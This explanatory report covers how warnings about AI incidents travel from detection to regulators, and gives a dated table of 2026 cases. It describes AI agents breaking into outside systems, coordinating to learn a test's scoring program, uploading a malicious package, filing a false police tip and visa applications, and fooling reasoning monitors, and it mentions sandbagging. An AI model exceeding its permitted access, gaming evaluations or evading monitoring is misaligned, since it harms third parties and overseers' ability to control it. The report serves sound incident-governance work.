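# How AI incident warnings get from detection to decision-makers

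## What an AI incident warning is and the stages it passes through

An AI incident warning is a message that tells named recipients about a danger from an AI system so that they can act. Unlike a raw report, it is based on at least a brief analysis of the danger. The danger may be a harm that has already happened and could happen again, an event that stopped short of harm, or an ability that testers have found in a model before anyone has misused it. The first person to notice is often an engineer, an outside tester or a victim. The people who can act on it usually work elsewhere, in another company or in a government, so the information changes hands several times and can stall or lose detail at each handover.

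Countries that warn their populations of storms, floods or gas leaks have decided in advance what counts as an emergency and who may start an alert. For AI, such arrangements are only partial. California has a reporting law, US federal agencies have published voluntary practices, and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation for economic policy, has published non-binding definitions. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the existing schemes and finds them inconsistent in how they define, classify, monitor for and report incidents.

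### Incidents, hazards, near misses and dangerous capabilities

The OECD's definitions turn on whether harm has happened. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, define an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which building, using or the failure of an AI system causes, even indirectly, at least one of four harms:

- injury or harm to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
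- violations of human rights, or of legal duties that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

If a hospital's scheduling model drops a patient from the urgent list and the patient gets worse, that is an incident.

An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to" one of the same harms. A test environment becomes a hazard when someone misconfigures its network filter and leaves a hole, even if no AI system ever finds the hole.

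Perset and Aranda classify near misses as hazards, meaning events that could have led to an incident. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* describes a possible example, citing a State Department official. The official said one of Anthropic's test models had submitted 19 visa applications through the department's public web form in August and one in May. The department processed none of them, and the model did not compromise the department's systems.

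A dangerous-capability finding involves no event. A tester might establish that an unreleased model can plan and carry out a break-in at a power company, although nobody has used it that way. The OECD has no separate word for this and would treat it as a hazard so far as it could lead to an incident. A closer term, "capabilities of concern", appears in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, for a workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The term covers abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society, such as help with biological weapons or advanced hacking. Because such a finding has no victim and no event date, a reporting rule that sets its deadline from the date of an event can miss it.

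The OECD's distinction between incidents and hazards also fits AI agents badly. An agent is a model that carries out long tasks with software tools and little supervision. If an agent breaks a limit set by its operator but harms nobody, that is only a hazard under the OECD's wording. For warnings, it makes more sense to count the breach itself as an incident, since the next agent to break the same limit may do damage. An AI incident is then an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm or breaches a limit set on it, and a near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. Under this wider definition, the visa applications look like an incident, provided nobody had told the model to send them.

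Laws differ on whether an incident must involve actual harm. Sidhu and colleagues note that the EU AI Act's definition of "serious incident" mainly covers harm that has already happened, while California's law also covers some events before any harm occurs, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

### What "Super Intelligence" means in US documents

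In American government papers since autumn 2026, "super intelligence" and "SI" mean artificial intelligence. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reported that the order requires federal agencies to use the new terms in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a hypothetical machine that surpasses people in every domain, but the order's definition, quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, refers to the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence. Agencies need not revise older regulations or contracts, so both the old and new terms remain in use.

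The new word matters here because the US government's incident definitions use it. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) defines the two central terms. An "SI control incident" occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits on the task or its means of human oversight. The definition does not require harm. A "near-miss" is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

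A control incident is "uninstructed" in the sense that the agent itself departed from its task. If an attacker hides a command in a web page and the agent obeys it, the agencies treat the action as instructed and the case as ordinary cybersecurity.

### Four acts that often belong to different bodies

When people say that a company "reported" an incident, they may mean that its staff noticed it, told a regulator, or alerted others at risk. Detecting an event, notifying a body of it, warning others and deciding what to do are separate acts, and one can happen without the rest. The Forum's slides similarly distinguish incident reporting, a formal, one-way notification to a designated authority after the event, from incident response, which is containment and repair in real time. They caution against assuming that a duty to report can replace the ability to respond. In the OECD's *Towards a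 common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) list 29 criteria for describing an incident and deliberately give no guidance on preventive or corrective action afterwards.

Different bodies carry out these acts because each act requires something different. Detection requires access to the signs of an incident, which Sidhu and colleagues point out may be spread across a cloud provider, a partner company and a downstream developer, none of whom sees the whole. Notification requires a recipient named by law or contract. A warning requires a sender who has seen more than one report and whom the recipients believe. A developer writing about its own product has an obvious interest in the warning's wording and timing. A decision requires control over the system or legal power over whoever controls it. Many proposals for AI therefore separate a finder, a coordinator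 who receives and sorts reports, and defenders who can respond.

When roles are split among separate bodies, each extra body adds a handover. Some bodies avoid one by combining roles. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, both tests models and is part of the government, so its findings begin with a public authority. TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu* reported the institute's finding that Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, in a test, had created false identities, contacted real people and tried to add malicious code to a widely used open-source project.

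These are the bodies that recur:

- Developers build and train the models and hold most of the records of what they do.
- Outside evaluators test models independently, often before release and with access that the developer grants.
- CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (formerly CAISI), is NIST's AI testing and standards centre and takes voluntary incident reports.
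- CISA is the US civilian cybersecurity agency and receives reports of computer break-ins, some of them mandatory.
- The SI Force is the White House task force on AI, with the Director of National Intelligence in the chair.
- The UK AI Security Institute tests frontier models for the British government.
- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act.
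- California's Office of Emergency Services receives developers' reports of "critical safety incidents" under the state law SB 53.

The SI Force is the newest of these, and its role is not yet settled. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that Trump announced it on 4 October 2026 with Clayton at its head. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) says it has 120 days to recommend a role for the federal government, and that its remit is likely to include the existing channels for reporting AI breaches and hacks. The force has already called such reporting a national security duty, but UA.News found no stated way to check compliance and no stated penalty. The practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published later in October leave reports of control incidents voluntary. The Justice Department's "Super Intelligence Task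 Force", which Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) covered in November, is a separate unit concerned with fraud and foreign interference.

### The five stages, followed through one invented case

A warning that reaches the right people passes through five stages. This scheme comes from warnings about other hazards, and some of its stages are much better established for AI than others.

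| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Standing for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Logs, agent transcripts, complaints, odd network traffic | A recognised event or finding, with evidence | Largely companies' own practice |
| Notification | The event and its evidence | A report in the hands of a body entitled to it | Partly law, partly voluntary |
| Triage and analysis | Reports of uneven quality | A judgement of credibility, severity, urgency and who is exposed | No standard classification |
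| Issuing | That judgement | A labelled warning to named recipients | A legal route for expert alerts in the EU; otherwise mainly an analogy with weather and civil alerts |
| Action | The warning | A shutdown, a repair, an order, or a decision to do nothing | Voluntary guidance, plus the recipient's general powers |

In an invented example, a testing firm examines an unreleased agent for a developer. It gives the agent three machines and an overnight programming task. On Tuesday morning, an engineer sees in the network log that the agent also logged in to a fourth machine, a server that another company uses to build its software. The agent had found a forgotten password in a configuration file. It read some files on the server and, as far as she can tell, changed nothing. Under the OECD's definitions, this is a near miss and therefore a hazard. Under the US practices, it is probably a control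 incident, unless the configuration file contained an attacker's instruction to log in.

Detection worked here because the firm kept a network log and somebody read it, but often neither happens. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 observed that ordinary monitoring of networks, devices and accounts may not capture unauthorised agent actions or changes in a model's behaviour. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. That figure covers only incidents that somebody noticed, so the share that monitors miss may well be higher. Near misses are even more likely to go unrecorded, because AI has no widely adopted system for collecting them. Evidence can also be lost. An AI system may behave differently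 under similar conditions, so the engineer saves the transcript and the logs at once, because a second run might not reproduce the login.

She can now report to five places. Under her contract, she reports to the developer. The US practices recommend telling the owner of any system that an agent has compromised. CISA handles the break-in itself. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* names CAISSI and an NSA centre for voluntary reports on the agent's behaviour. The recipients need different information. The server's owner needs times and file names, while the voluntary reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why.

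Reports go astray at this stage for mundane reasons. Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026) describes how a researcher, Guillaume Valadon, found access keys to CISA's own cloud systems in a public code repository. Nobody answered his nine notification emails, and CISA learned of the leak on 15 May 2026, when a reporter asked about it. The agency later conceded that its reporting channels "were not well defined". No AI system was involved, but an evaluator with an AI finding can have the same trouble finding the right inbox.

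Suppose her report reaches CAISSI and analysts there triage it. They confirm that the transcript matches the network log, which makes the report credible. Then they find a second report, from another developer, about an agent that used a password left in the same supplier's configuration template. The danger therefore extends to every testing firm that uses the template, which neither finder could have known alone. Analysts could easily miss this link. Without a standard classification, two companies may grade and describe the same failure differently, and Sidhu and colleagues list as an open question whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many. Reviewers facing many alerts may also never compare the two reports.

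The warning is short. It goes to the supplier and to the firms known to use the template, describes the weakness, lists what to check, and carries a status label marking it as real and preliminary. Some information is lost even when this goes well. The developer may object to naming its model, the analysts' doubts are cut to a phrase, and a firm missing from the address list doesn't receive the warning. Deciding when to send the warning is harder. A sender who waits for certainty raises fewer false alarms, which matters because people stop listening to senders who raise many, but the warning may then arrive after the next break-in. Under the US practices, companies should share details publicly, where appropriate, as early as feasible. The practices are voluntary guidance for companies, so they don't determine which public body should issue a warning like this one.

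Each recipient then acts on the warning. The supplier corrects the template, the testing firms replace passwords and rebuild their environments, the developer pauses similar agents, and officials decide whether to ask for more. These responses may fail if the incident moves too quickly. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, workshop participants feared that agent failures could unfold faster than human responders can react. The responses may also fail if the recipients are unprepared. CISA had no plan for a GitHub or cloud incident when it learned of its leaked keys, so it had to write one during the response. Replacing the keys took longer than expected because its systems are complex and connect to those of many partners. A testing firm that receives the invented warning would be similarly unprepared if nobody there knew which machines relied on the old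 password.

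## How long warnings took to arrive in the incidents of 2026

In most of the incidents that came to light in 2026, weeks or months passed before anyone outside the developer heard of them. The table lists eight cases and gives the lag from each event to the earliest known date on which someone other than the developer and its contractors learned of it. Where an account gives only a month, the lag is a range that allows for any day of that month. A dash marks a date missing from the accounts. The dates for the Medicare portal and the Gemini test are provisional.

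| Incident | Event | First noticed by | Developer aware | Affected party told | Government told | Public told | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic model breaks into outside systems | January | Anthropic | August | By 9 September | – | 9 September | 221–251 at most |
| Anthropic models break into three organisations | From April | Anthropic | 24 July | 27 July (one not reached) | – | 30 July | 88–117 for the earliest |
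| Google's Gemini test | May | – | – | – | – | About 19 September | 111–141 |
| Anthropic model files 20 visa applications | One in May 2026; 19 in August 2025 or August 2026 | Anthropic | Late September | 8 October | 8 October | 9–10 October | 130–160 for the one; 403–433 or 38–68 for the 19 |
| OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | – | August | 10 September | 10 September | September | 84 |
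| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | Noticed it itself | – | 16 July | 5 at most |
| Anthropic model sends a false police tip | 18 July | Anthropic | 28 September | 7 October | 7 October (police), 9 October (White House) | 9 October | 81 |
| Anthropic model acts without permission in a UK government test | 25–28 July | UK AI Security Institute | – | – | On detection | 4 August | 7–10, to publication |

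### How far the dates can be trusted

Developers supplied most of these dates, and outsiders can check only a few. Hugging Face published its own notice of the attack, and the Philadelphia police know when the false tip reached their website. Most of the other affected organisations are anonymous. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* notes that Anthropic's October report did not name the outside bodies, and that the company said some of them had requested this. The reason is fair, but it prevents anyone else from asking those bodies when they heard.

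Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, complained in a letter of 2 September to Anthropic's chief executive that the company had not released the logs he had asked for. He added that it had not said how often, over the past year, a model in internal use had acted outside its authorised container, the sealed environment in which it is supposed to work. Without such a count, the disclosed cases could be nearly all of the incidents or a small part of them.

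The sample is also skewed. The table includes only incidents that somebody has found and made public, so it leaves out the slowest warnings, which nobody has sent yet. That makes the lags look shorter than they are. On the other hand, all of Anthropic's own cases came to light during one summer and autumn of searching through old records, and such a search turns up old events. A developer that reads its records every day should find new incidents sooner. For both reasons, the figures are a poor forecast of how long the next warning will take, though they show where the time went in these cases.

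### Hugging Face: the victim noticed before the developer

Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI established only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them. It reported the incident publicly on 21 July. According to Virtualization Review (2026), OpenAI had been measuring the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, with their usual refusals reduced and in an environment without direct internet access.

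The developer had the agents' records, but it didn't connect the attack with its own test until four days after Hugging Face's public notice. The nine-day lag was short compared with the others in the table, but it mattered more than its length suggests. During that time, Hugging Face could repair its own systems but could not stop the agents or tell other possible targets what the agents had been set to do.

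An independent account took even longer. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a brief investigation on 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended. It reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be to learn how the test's scoring program worked. Defenders need to know the number of agents early, because shutting off hundreds of runaway agents that share what they learn is much more work than shutting off one.

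### Anthropic's break-ins: nobody noticed for months

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases of its own. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the dates. On Thursday 23 July, the company stopped all its cyber evaluations and began to review transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model wrote and did. By Friday it had identified three organisations whose systems its models had entered without permission. On Monday it notified them and Irregular, the outside firm that had built the tests, though it had still not managed to reach one of the three organisations when it published its account on Thursday 30 July.

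The earliest of these break-ins happened in April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the connection was open and neither company knew. The transcripts were available throughout, and once Anthropic started searching, it needed about a day to find all three cases among 141,006 test runs. All but three of the 88 to 117 days between the earliest break-in and the notification passed before Anthropic noticed anything. Reading the logs as the tests ran could have saved about three months, whereas a faster procedure for contacting victims would have saved only a weekend. Anthropic lists real-time monitoring among the measures that would have helped.

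The two victims that Anthropic reached had not noticed either. In one of the incidents, a model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install Python software. PyPI's security systems automatically removed the package after about an hour, by which time 15 systems had run it. No warning followed, apparently because nobody had reason to connect one bad package among many with an AI test. After its review in July, Anthropic told the PyPI team what had happened.

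That review missed a case. In a longer assessment, which Infosecurity Magazine dates to 9 September, Anthropic disclosed that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January. To disclose quickly, the company had used an AI agent to search the transcripts in July, and the search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. The oldest known break-in came to light partly because METR, which was preparing an independent investigation, had asked to see the records, and staff found those runs in August while assembling the material.

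Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the four known cases again, but no others of similar or greater severity. This is better evidence than the July search, but one of Anthropic's own experiments gives a reason for caution. It tested new monitors that check a model's written reasoning after the event, and they would have missed the PyPI incident because the model repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation and the monitors also accepted this as true. Separate monitors that block actions while a model is working reliably caught such behaviour.

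### What Anthropic's quick disclosure got wrong

Anthropic publicly described the three break-ins six days after discovering them. That was fast, but the speed made the account somewhat less accurate. On 30 July the company said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because people had left a connection open and the models had attacked real systems, mistaking them for part of the exercise.

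In September Anthropic withdrew that interpretation. Its researchers had restarted the model Mythos 5 from chosen points in the PyPI transcript and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of harm but continued much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless in pursuit of the task. The company conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they had written, and it blamed the haste of the first analysis.

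The correction came 41 days after the original statement, and it would change what a recipient does. Somebody who read only the July account would check the network settings of their test environments, but after the September account they would also want to know how the model behaves when a setting is wrong. The affected organisations needed the facts in July, so the correction is not a good argument for having waited until September. Anthropic could have published the dates, the open connection and the number of victims just as quickly without stating a cause.

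### The police tip and the visa applications

After the break-ins, Anthropic turned to less serious cases. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026), a conservative commentary, quotes the company as explaining that it had looked first for incidents as severe as those of the summer and then for cases in which a model had used real websites in ways nobody intended.

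In one of these incidents, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Anthropic had asked the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms.

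Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) gives the later dates from a police statement. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, told the police on 7 October and met them the next day. It published its report on 9 October. The model's action went unnoticed for 72 days, and the police learned of it nine days after that. The police had not noticed the tip themselves because it went to spam and never reached an investigator.

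The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable. Most of the delay was in detection, but the nine days between finding the tip and reporting it also mattered. When Anthropic found the tip, it stopped the test process and added a check for future tests, which protected other websites. But during those nine days the police could not search their own records for other false tips, because they did not know there was anything to search for.

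With hundreds of millions of transcripts to get through, it was reasonable for Anthropic to look for break-ins before stray web forms. But this leaves the developer to decide what counts as minor. Anthropic said that these cases had minimal real-world impact, which was true of a tip that went to spam. If an investigator had believed it, the police might have spent days on it or questioned an innocent person. A police force is better placed than an AI company to judge that risk.

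Sources disagree about when 19 of the 20 visa applications were submitted. PJ Media, citing a State Department official, dates them to August 2025. HuffPost's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ*, a Greek report that credits Anthropic and the *Washington Post*, dates them to August 2026. Both date the remaining application to May 2026. Neither account is strong enough to settle the disagreement.

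The year the 19 applications were submitted determines the kind of failure as well as the length of the lag. If they date from 2025, they went unnoticed for more than a year, and late detection would be the main failure. If they date from August 2026, the model submitted them after Anthropic had begun its review and published its first findings. That would mean the company had not yet applied those findings to all its tests, and was still running some with the same kind of gap while it searched for earlier examples.

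Two accounts also give different dates for when officials heard, but both can be true, since Anthropic said that it had notified each agency and also briefed the White House. PJ Media reports that Anthropic contacted officials about the visa applications on Thursday 8 October. The Business Times quotes the SI Force as saying that the company made contact on Friday 9 October about incidents that it had discovered in late September. If each agency was told separately, the Philadelphia police heard on 7 October, the State Department on the 8th and the SI Force on the 9th. The White House responded the same day with what *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) described as a mandate to report.

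### The Medicare portal and the Gemini test

An OpenAI agent got into Australia's Medicare portal on 18 June. OpenAI learned of it in August, and the Australian government heard on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion. CNA's *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police website* (2026) reports that OpenAI apologised that month and calls the case the first known instance of an AI agent exploiting a government website.

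Detection and reporting both failed in this case. The intrusion went unnoticed for 44 to 74 days, depending on when in August OpenAI found out, and the government did not know for another 10 to 40 days. Even 10 days is longer than the three days Anthropic took to notify the organisations its models had broken into, or the nine it took to notify the police. Of the eight cases, this is the clearest example of a developer knowing about an incident and not promptly reporting it.

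A developer may need some of that time to establish that the agent was its own, which system the agent entered and what it did there. A mistaken report about a national health service would cause needless alarm. But the operator of a portal has records that the developer lacks. A short preliminary notice, marked as unconfirmed, would have let the Australians start checking those records while OpenAI checked its transcripts.

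The Google event occurred during a test of its Gemini model in May. A press report prompted Google to confirm it publicly around 19 September, 111 to 141 days later. Without the date on which Google first knew, it is impossible to say whether the company noticed late or noticed early and kept quiet.

### The UK institute's test: reported in about a week

The UK AI Security Institute had a similar incident in its own testing and made it public much sooner. Its runs took place on 25–28 July. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) records that the institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet. That was seven days after the last run and ten after the first. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, whereas Anthropic and Irregular had believed their models had none.

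That difference probably explains part of the speed. A tester who knows that a model can reach real systems has a reason to check what it did there, while Anthropic and Irregular thought there was nothing outside the simulation to check. The institute also needed fewer handovers, since it ran the test itself and belongs to the government. It had less to lose commercially, too, because the model was another organisation's.

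Timing also helped. The institute's runs began four days after OpenAI's public report on Hugging Face, when anyone testing a model for hacking ability had a new reason to read the transcripts. Anthropic's break-ins of January and April happened before any such warning. A fairer comparison would be between the institute's week and the time a developer now takes to report a new incident. The closest case is the false police tip, which the model sent one week before the institute's first run. The police heard about it nine weeks after the institute had published.

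## Who notices an incident and who receives the report

Of the eight incidents in the table above, Anthropic found four in its own records, Hugging Face noticed one in which it was the victim, and the UK AI Security Institute caught one during its own test. Each had different evidence. A developer can read what its model wrote but may know nothing about the server the model reached, while the server's owner can see the intrusion but not the instructions that led to it.

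| Who may notice | What they can see | What they tend to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' automated monitors | Prompts, outputs and tool use, in volumes no team could read | Unfamiliar failures, and effects on other companies' systems |
| Developers' staff | Unreleased models, internal tests, doubts that no monitor measures | Records that nobody opens |
| Outside evaluators | Dangerous abilities and misconduct in tests they design | Behaviour after the test, or beyond the access they have |
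| Affected people and organisations | Damage or intrusion on their own side | The cause, and harm spread thinly over many people |
| Open-source investigators | Posted transcripts, public code, internet records | Private logs, and agents running on local machines |
| Media-based databases | Patterns across published cases | Anything unpublished, including most near misses |

### What automated monitors miss

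Developers usually monitor in layers. As Sidhu and colleagues describe it, fast classifiers screen prompts and answers in real time, slower ones examine whatever the fast ones flag, and developers periodically review stored logs for failures that real-time checks cannot detect.

The best figure on how much such systems miss comes from a study of ordinary commercial services, *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Yan et al., 2025). In the generative AI services, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents, the figure quoted earlier, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. This is partly because the generative AI services were new, with 45.9% still in development or preview. Their monitoring was also less varied, with about 26 distinct monitors per 100 monitor-reported incidents, compared with 74 elsewhere. Of the incidents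 that monitors reported, 11.0% were false alarms, compared with 6.6% of those that people reported.

These were production faults, and an agent that breaks out of a test may leave quite different signs, so the 38.3% cannot be used to estimate how many dangerous incidents a developer's monitors will miss. It does support the narrower point that a company will miss many problems if it relies on automated alerts alone and gives engineers and customers no easy way to report them.

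### Staff, evaluators and victims

Employees may notice a danger and still not report it. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) imagine a company where some staff think a new system threatens national security but do not know whom to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. The paper proposes that the US government regularly interview employees of leading developers, staff at least one hotline with people who can recognise an AI emergency, and station auditors inside the companies, as nuclear regulators do with resident inspectors.

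These measures would catch different problems. A hotline depends on an employee deciding to call, while an interview also reaches people who would never have called. Neither would have helped with Anthropic's break-ins in April, because nobody at the company knew of the open connection. An auditor with access to the network logs might have found it.

Outside evaluators have less to lose from bad news, but they depend on the developer for access. Mehta (2026) points out in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that national institutes often get more restricted access than a company's own testers. A model may also recognise a test and deliberately underperform (sandbagging), and an evaluator who can only send prompts and read replies is unlikely to detect this.

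Victims are the least reliable at noticing incidents. Hugging Face noticed its attackers, but the Philadelphia police and the two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had noticed nothing. Sidhu and colleagues add that when harm is diffuse, the developer may have no sign of it, so detection depends entirely on the people affected. Suppose a tenant-screening model wrongly rejects one applicant in each of 500 towns. Each applicant sees only one refusal, and few would have reason to suspect an AI system.

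### What outsiders can find in public

Some incidents can be detected without cooperation from developers. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists and listed 12 traces that an AI system outside human control might leave. The most practical is the transcript a user posts after a model has deceived or defied them. The Loss of Control Observatory, run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, has documented hundreds of incidents by collecting such posts. Another trace is over-thoroughness, where an agent does far more than its task requires.

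A capable agent usually runs on a model hosted by one of a few large cloud providers, so each step of its reasoning sends traffic to that provider. Bollinger and colleagues call this traffic the most reliable detection point now available and argue that independent monitors can use it with existing methods. But outsiders can rarely see the traffic, and the researchers acknowledge that the cloud providers are the ones who can. They rate the method's feasibility as medium. For spotting an agent that copies itself across servers, they rate feasibility as low unless a regulator can demand access. Agents that run entirely on local machines leave even less for an outsider to find.

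Public evidence may not be enough to trace an incident to an AI company. Any investigator could read the code of the malicious package that an Anthropic model uploaded to PyPI, but the code probably contained nothing that pointed to an AI company.

Databases built from news reports record incidents even later. The OECD's incident monitor scans reputable media, while the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository also accept reports from the public. None could have included Anthropic's January break-in based on news coverage before the company published it on 9 September. The databases are more useful for finding recurring failures, though this is currently difficult. The AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes, but according to Sidhu and colleagues, nobody has applied any of them to the whole collection.

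### A route from finder to defender

Whoever notices something still needs to know where to send it. Kraprayoon, O’Brien and Ee (2024), in *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, proposed a route for the United States, known as coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities. A dual-use capability is an ability that could do serious harm but may also help people defend themselves, such as finding flaws in software. The model is the practice in cybersecurity of telling a software maker about a flaw privately, so that it can fix the flaw before attackers hear of it. Congress has not set up the scheme, which would work as follows:

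1. A finder establishes that a model has a dangerous ability. The finder may be the developer, a contracted tester, an independent researcher or a government evaluator.
2. The finding goes to a central coordinator. Developers of the most advanced models would have a legal duty to report. Others could report voluntarily, and a researcher or employee could go straight to the coordinator if the developer kept quiet.
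3. The coordinator checks what kind of danger the report describes, sorts it by priority and sends it to the working group for that danger.
4. The working group, led by one agency, verifies the finding and plans a response. There would be separate groups for biological weapons, hacking, nuclear weapons and so on.
5. Defenders act. The developer might restrict access to the model while agencies and companies repair whatever it could attack. Threats of hundreds or thousands of deaths would go up to the president and the National Security Council.

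A report would describe the model, the tests and their results, the computing power used and the safeguards. It would leave out the model's architecture, training data and training techniques, which are trade secrets and would help anyone trying to build a copy.

The proposal responds to four gaps, as they stood in 2024:

- **Evaluation.** Tests for dangerous abilities were unreliable, and experts disagreed about which abilities counted as dangerous.
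- **Reporting.** Companies feared leaks and penalties. A researcher who got a model to infer nuclear secrets might break the law just by doing so, and there was no obvious office to tell.
- **Coordination.** The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, received some mandatory reports but had neither the task nor the staff to pass them on widely.
- **Defence.** No agency clearly owned newer risks, such as a model that deceives its operators or acts on its own.

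The scheme does little about the evaluation gap beyond a request that Congress fund more government testing. This is a serious limit, because fast reporting doesn't help with dangers that testing misses.

Kraprayoon and colleagues estimated that the coordinator would need 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports, mostly from five to ten companies. At the upper end, each employee would handle about 67 reports. The estimate covers findings about capabilities, not incidents, because the coordinator's purpose is to prevent the worst incidents. An office that also took reports of misbehaving agents would need more people.

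### The cyber scenario, and how it would run today

In the proposal's hypothetical example, a developer discovers partway through training that its new model has become much better at finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The developer tells the coordinator, which passes the report to CISA, which heads the cyber working group. CISA repeats the evaluation, finds the result alarming and alerts the National Security Council. Meanwhile, the developer tightens security around the model and limits its release. Over the following year, agencies and the developer use the model to find and repair weaknesses in many sectors. When a hostile state then builds a similar model and attacks, the attack achieves very little.

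The scenario favors the scheme because the developer finds the danger itself and reports it at once, and the adversary needs a year to catch up. In July 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. The test itself caused the first harm, so a report based on its results could not have given Hugging Face any lead time. Only a warning based on earlier, weaker models could have done so.

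Most of the institutions in the scenario have also changed. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, the basis for the mandatory reports to BIS, was revoked in January 2025. The US AI Safety Institute, which was to provide technical expertise, became CAISI that year and has since become CAISSI. Mehta says that its role is now standards and innovation, and that its evaluations concentrate on demonstrable cyber, biological and chemical risks. Neither CAISSI nor BIS has a mandate to require incident reports, though the administration is designing a federal reporting system.

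CISA's position is less clear than in 2024. It was absent from the SI Force at the start (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*) and was still absent on 2 November, when experts said the force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without it (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*). But a report covered in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) recommends making CISA the lead agency for protecting the AI industry.

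The government-industry councils that were to be the model for the working groups have also changed. In July 2026 CISA established ANCHOR-CI, a new framework of advisory councils (Edwards, 2026, *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*). The framework advises the Department of Homeland Security and can operate for two years, with a possible extension. An advisory council could discuss an AI threat, but it is not the same as a working group with an agreed plan for responding to one.

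Patching is the part of the scenario closest to reality. Some developers have delayed the wide release of their strongest models so that partners could fix weaknesses first (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*). The clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, opened in July 2026 under a June executive order. AI developers and operators of essential services use it to share information about software flaws that AI systems have found, without duplicating one another's work (Reuters, *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*).

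Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* lists the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War as the managers of Gold Eagle and notes that participation is voluntary. Gold Eagle checks incoming reports, removes duplicates and passes confirmed flaws to software makers and operators through an existing disclosure platform at Carnegie Mellon University. Engineers from industry and government then decide what to fix first.

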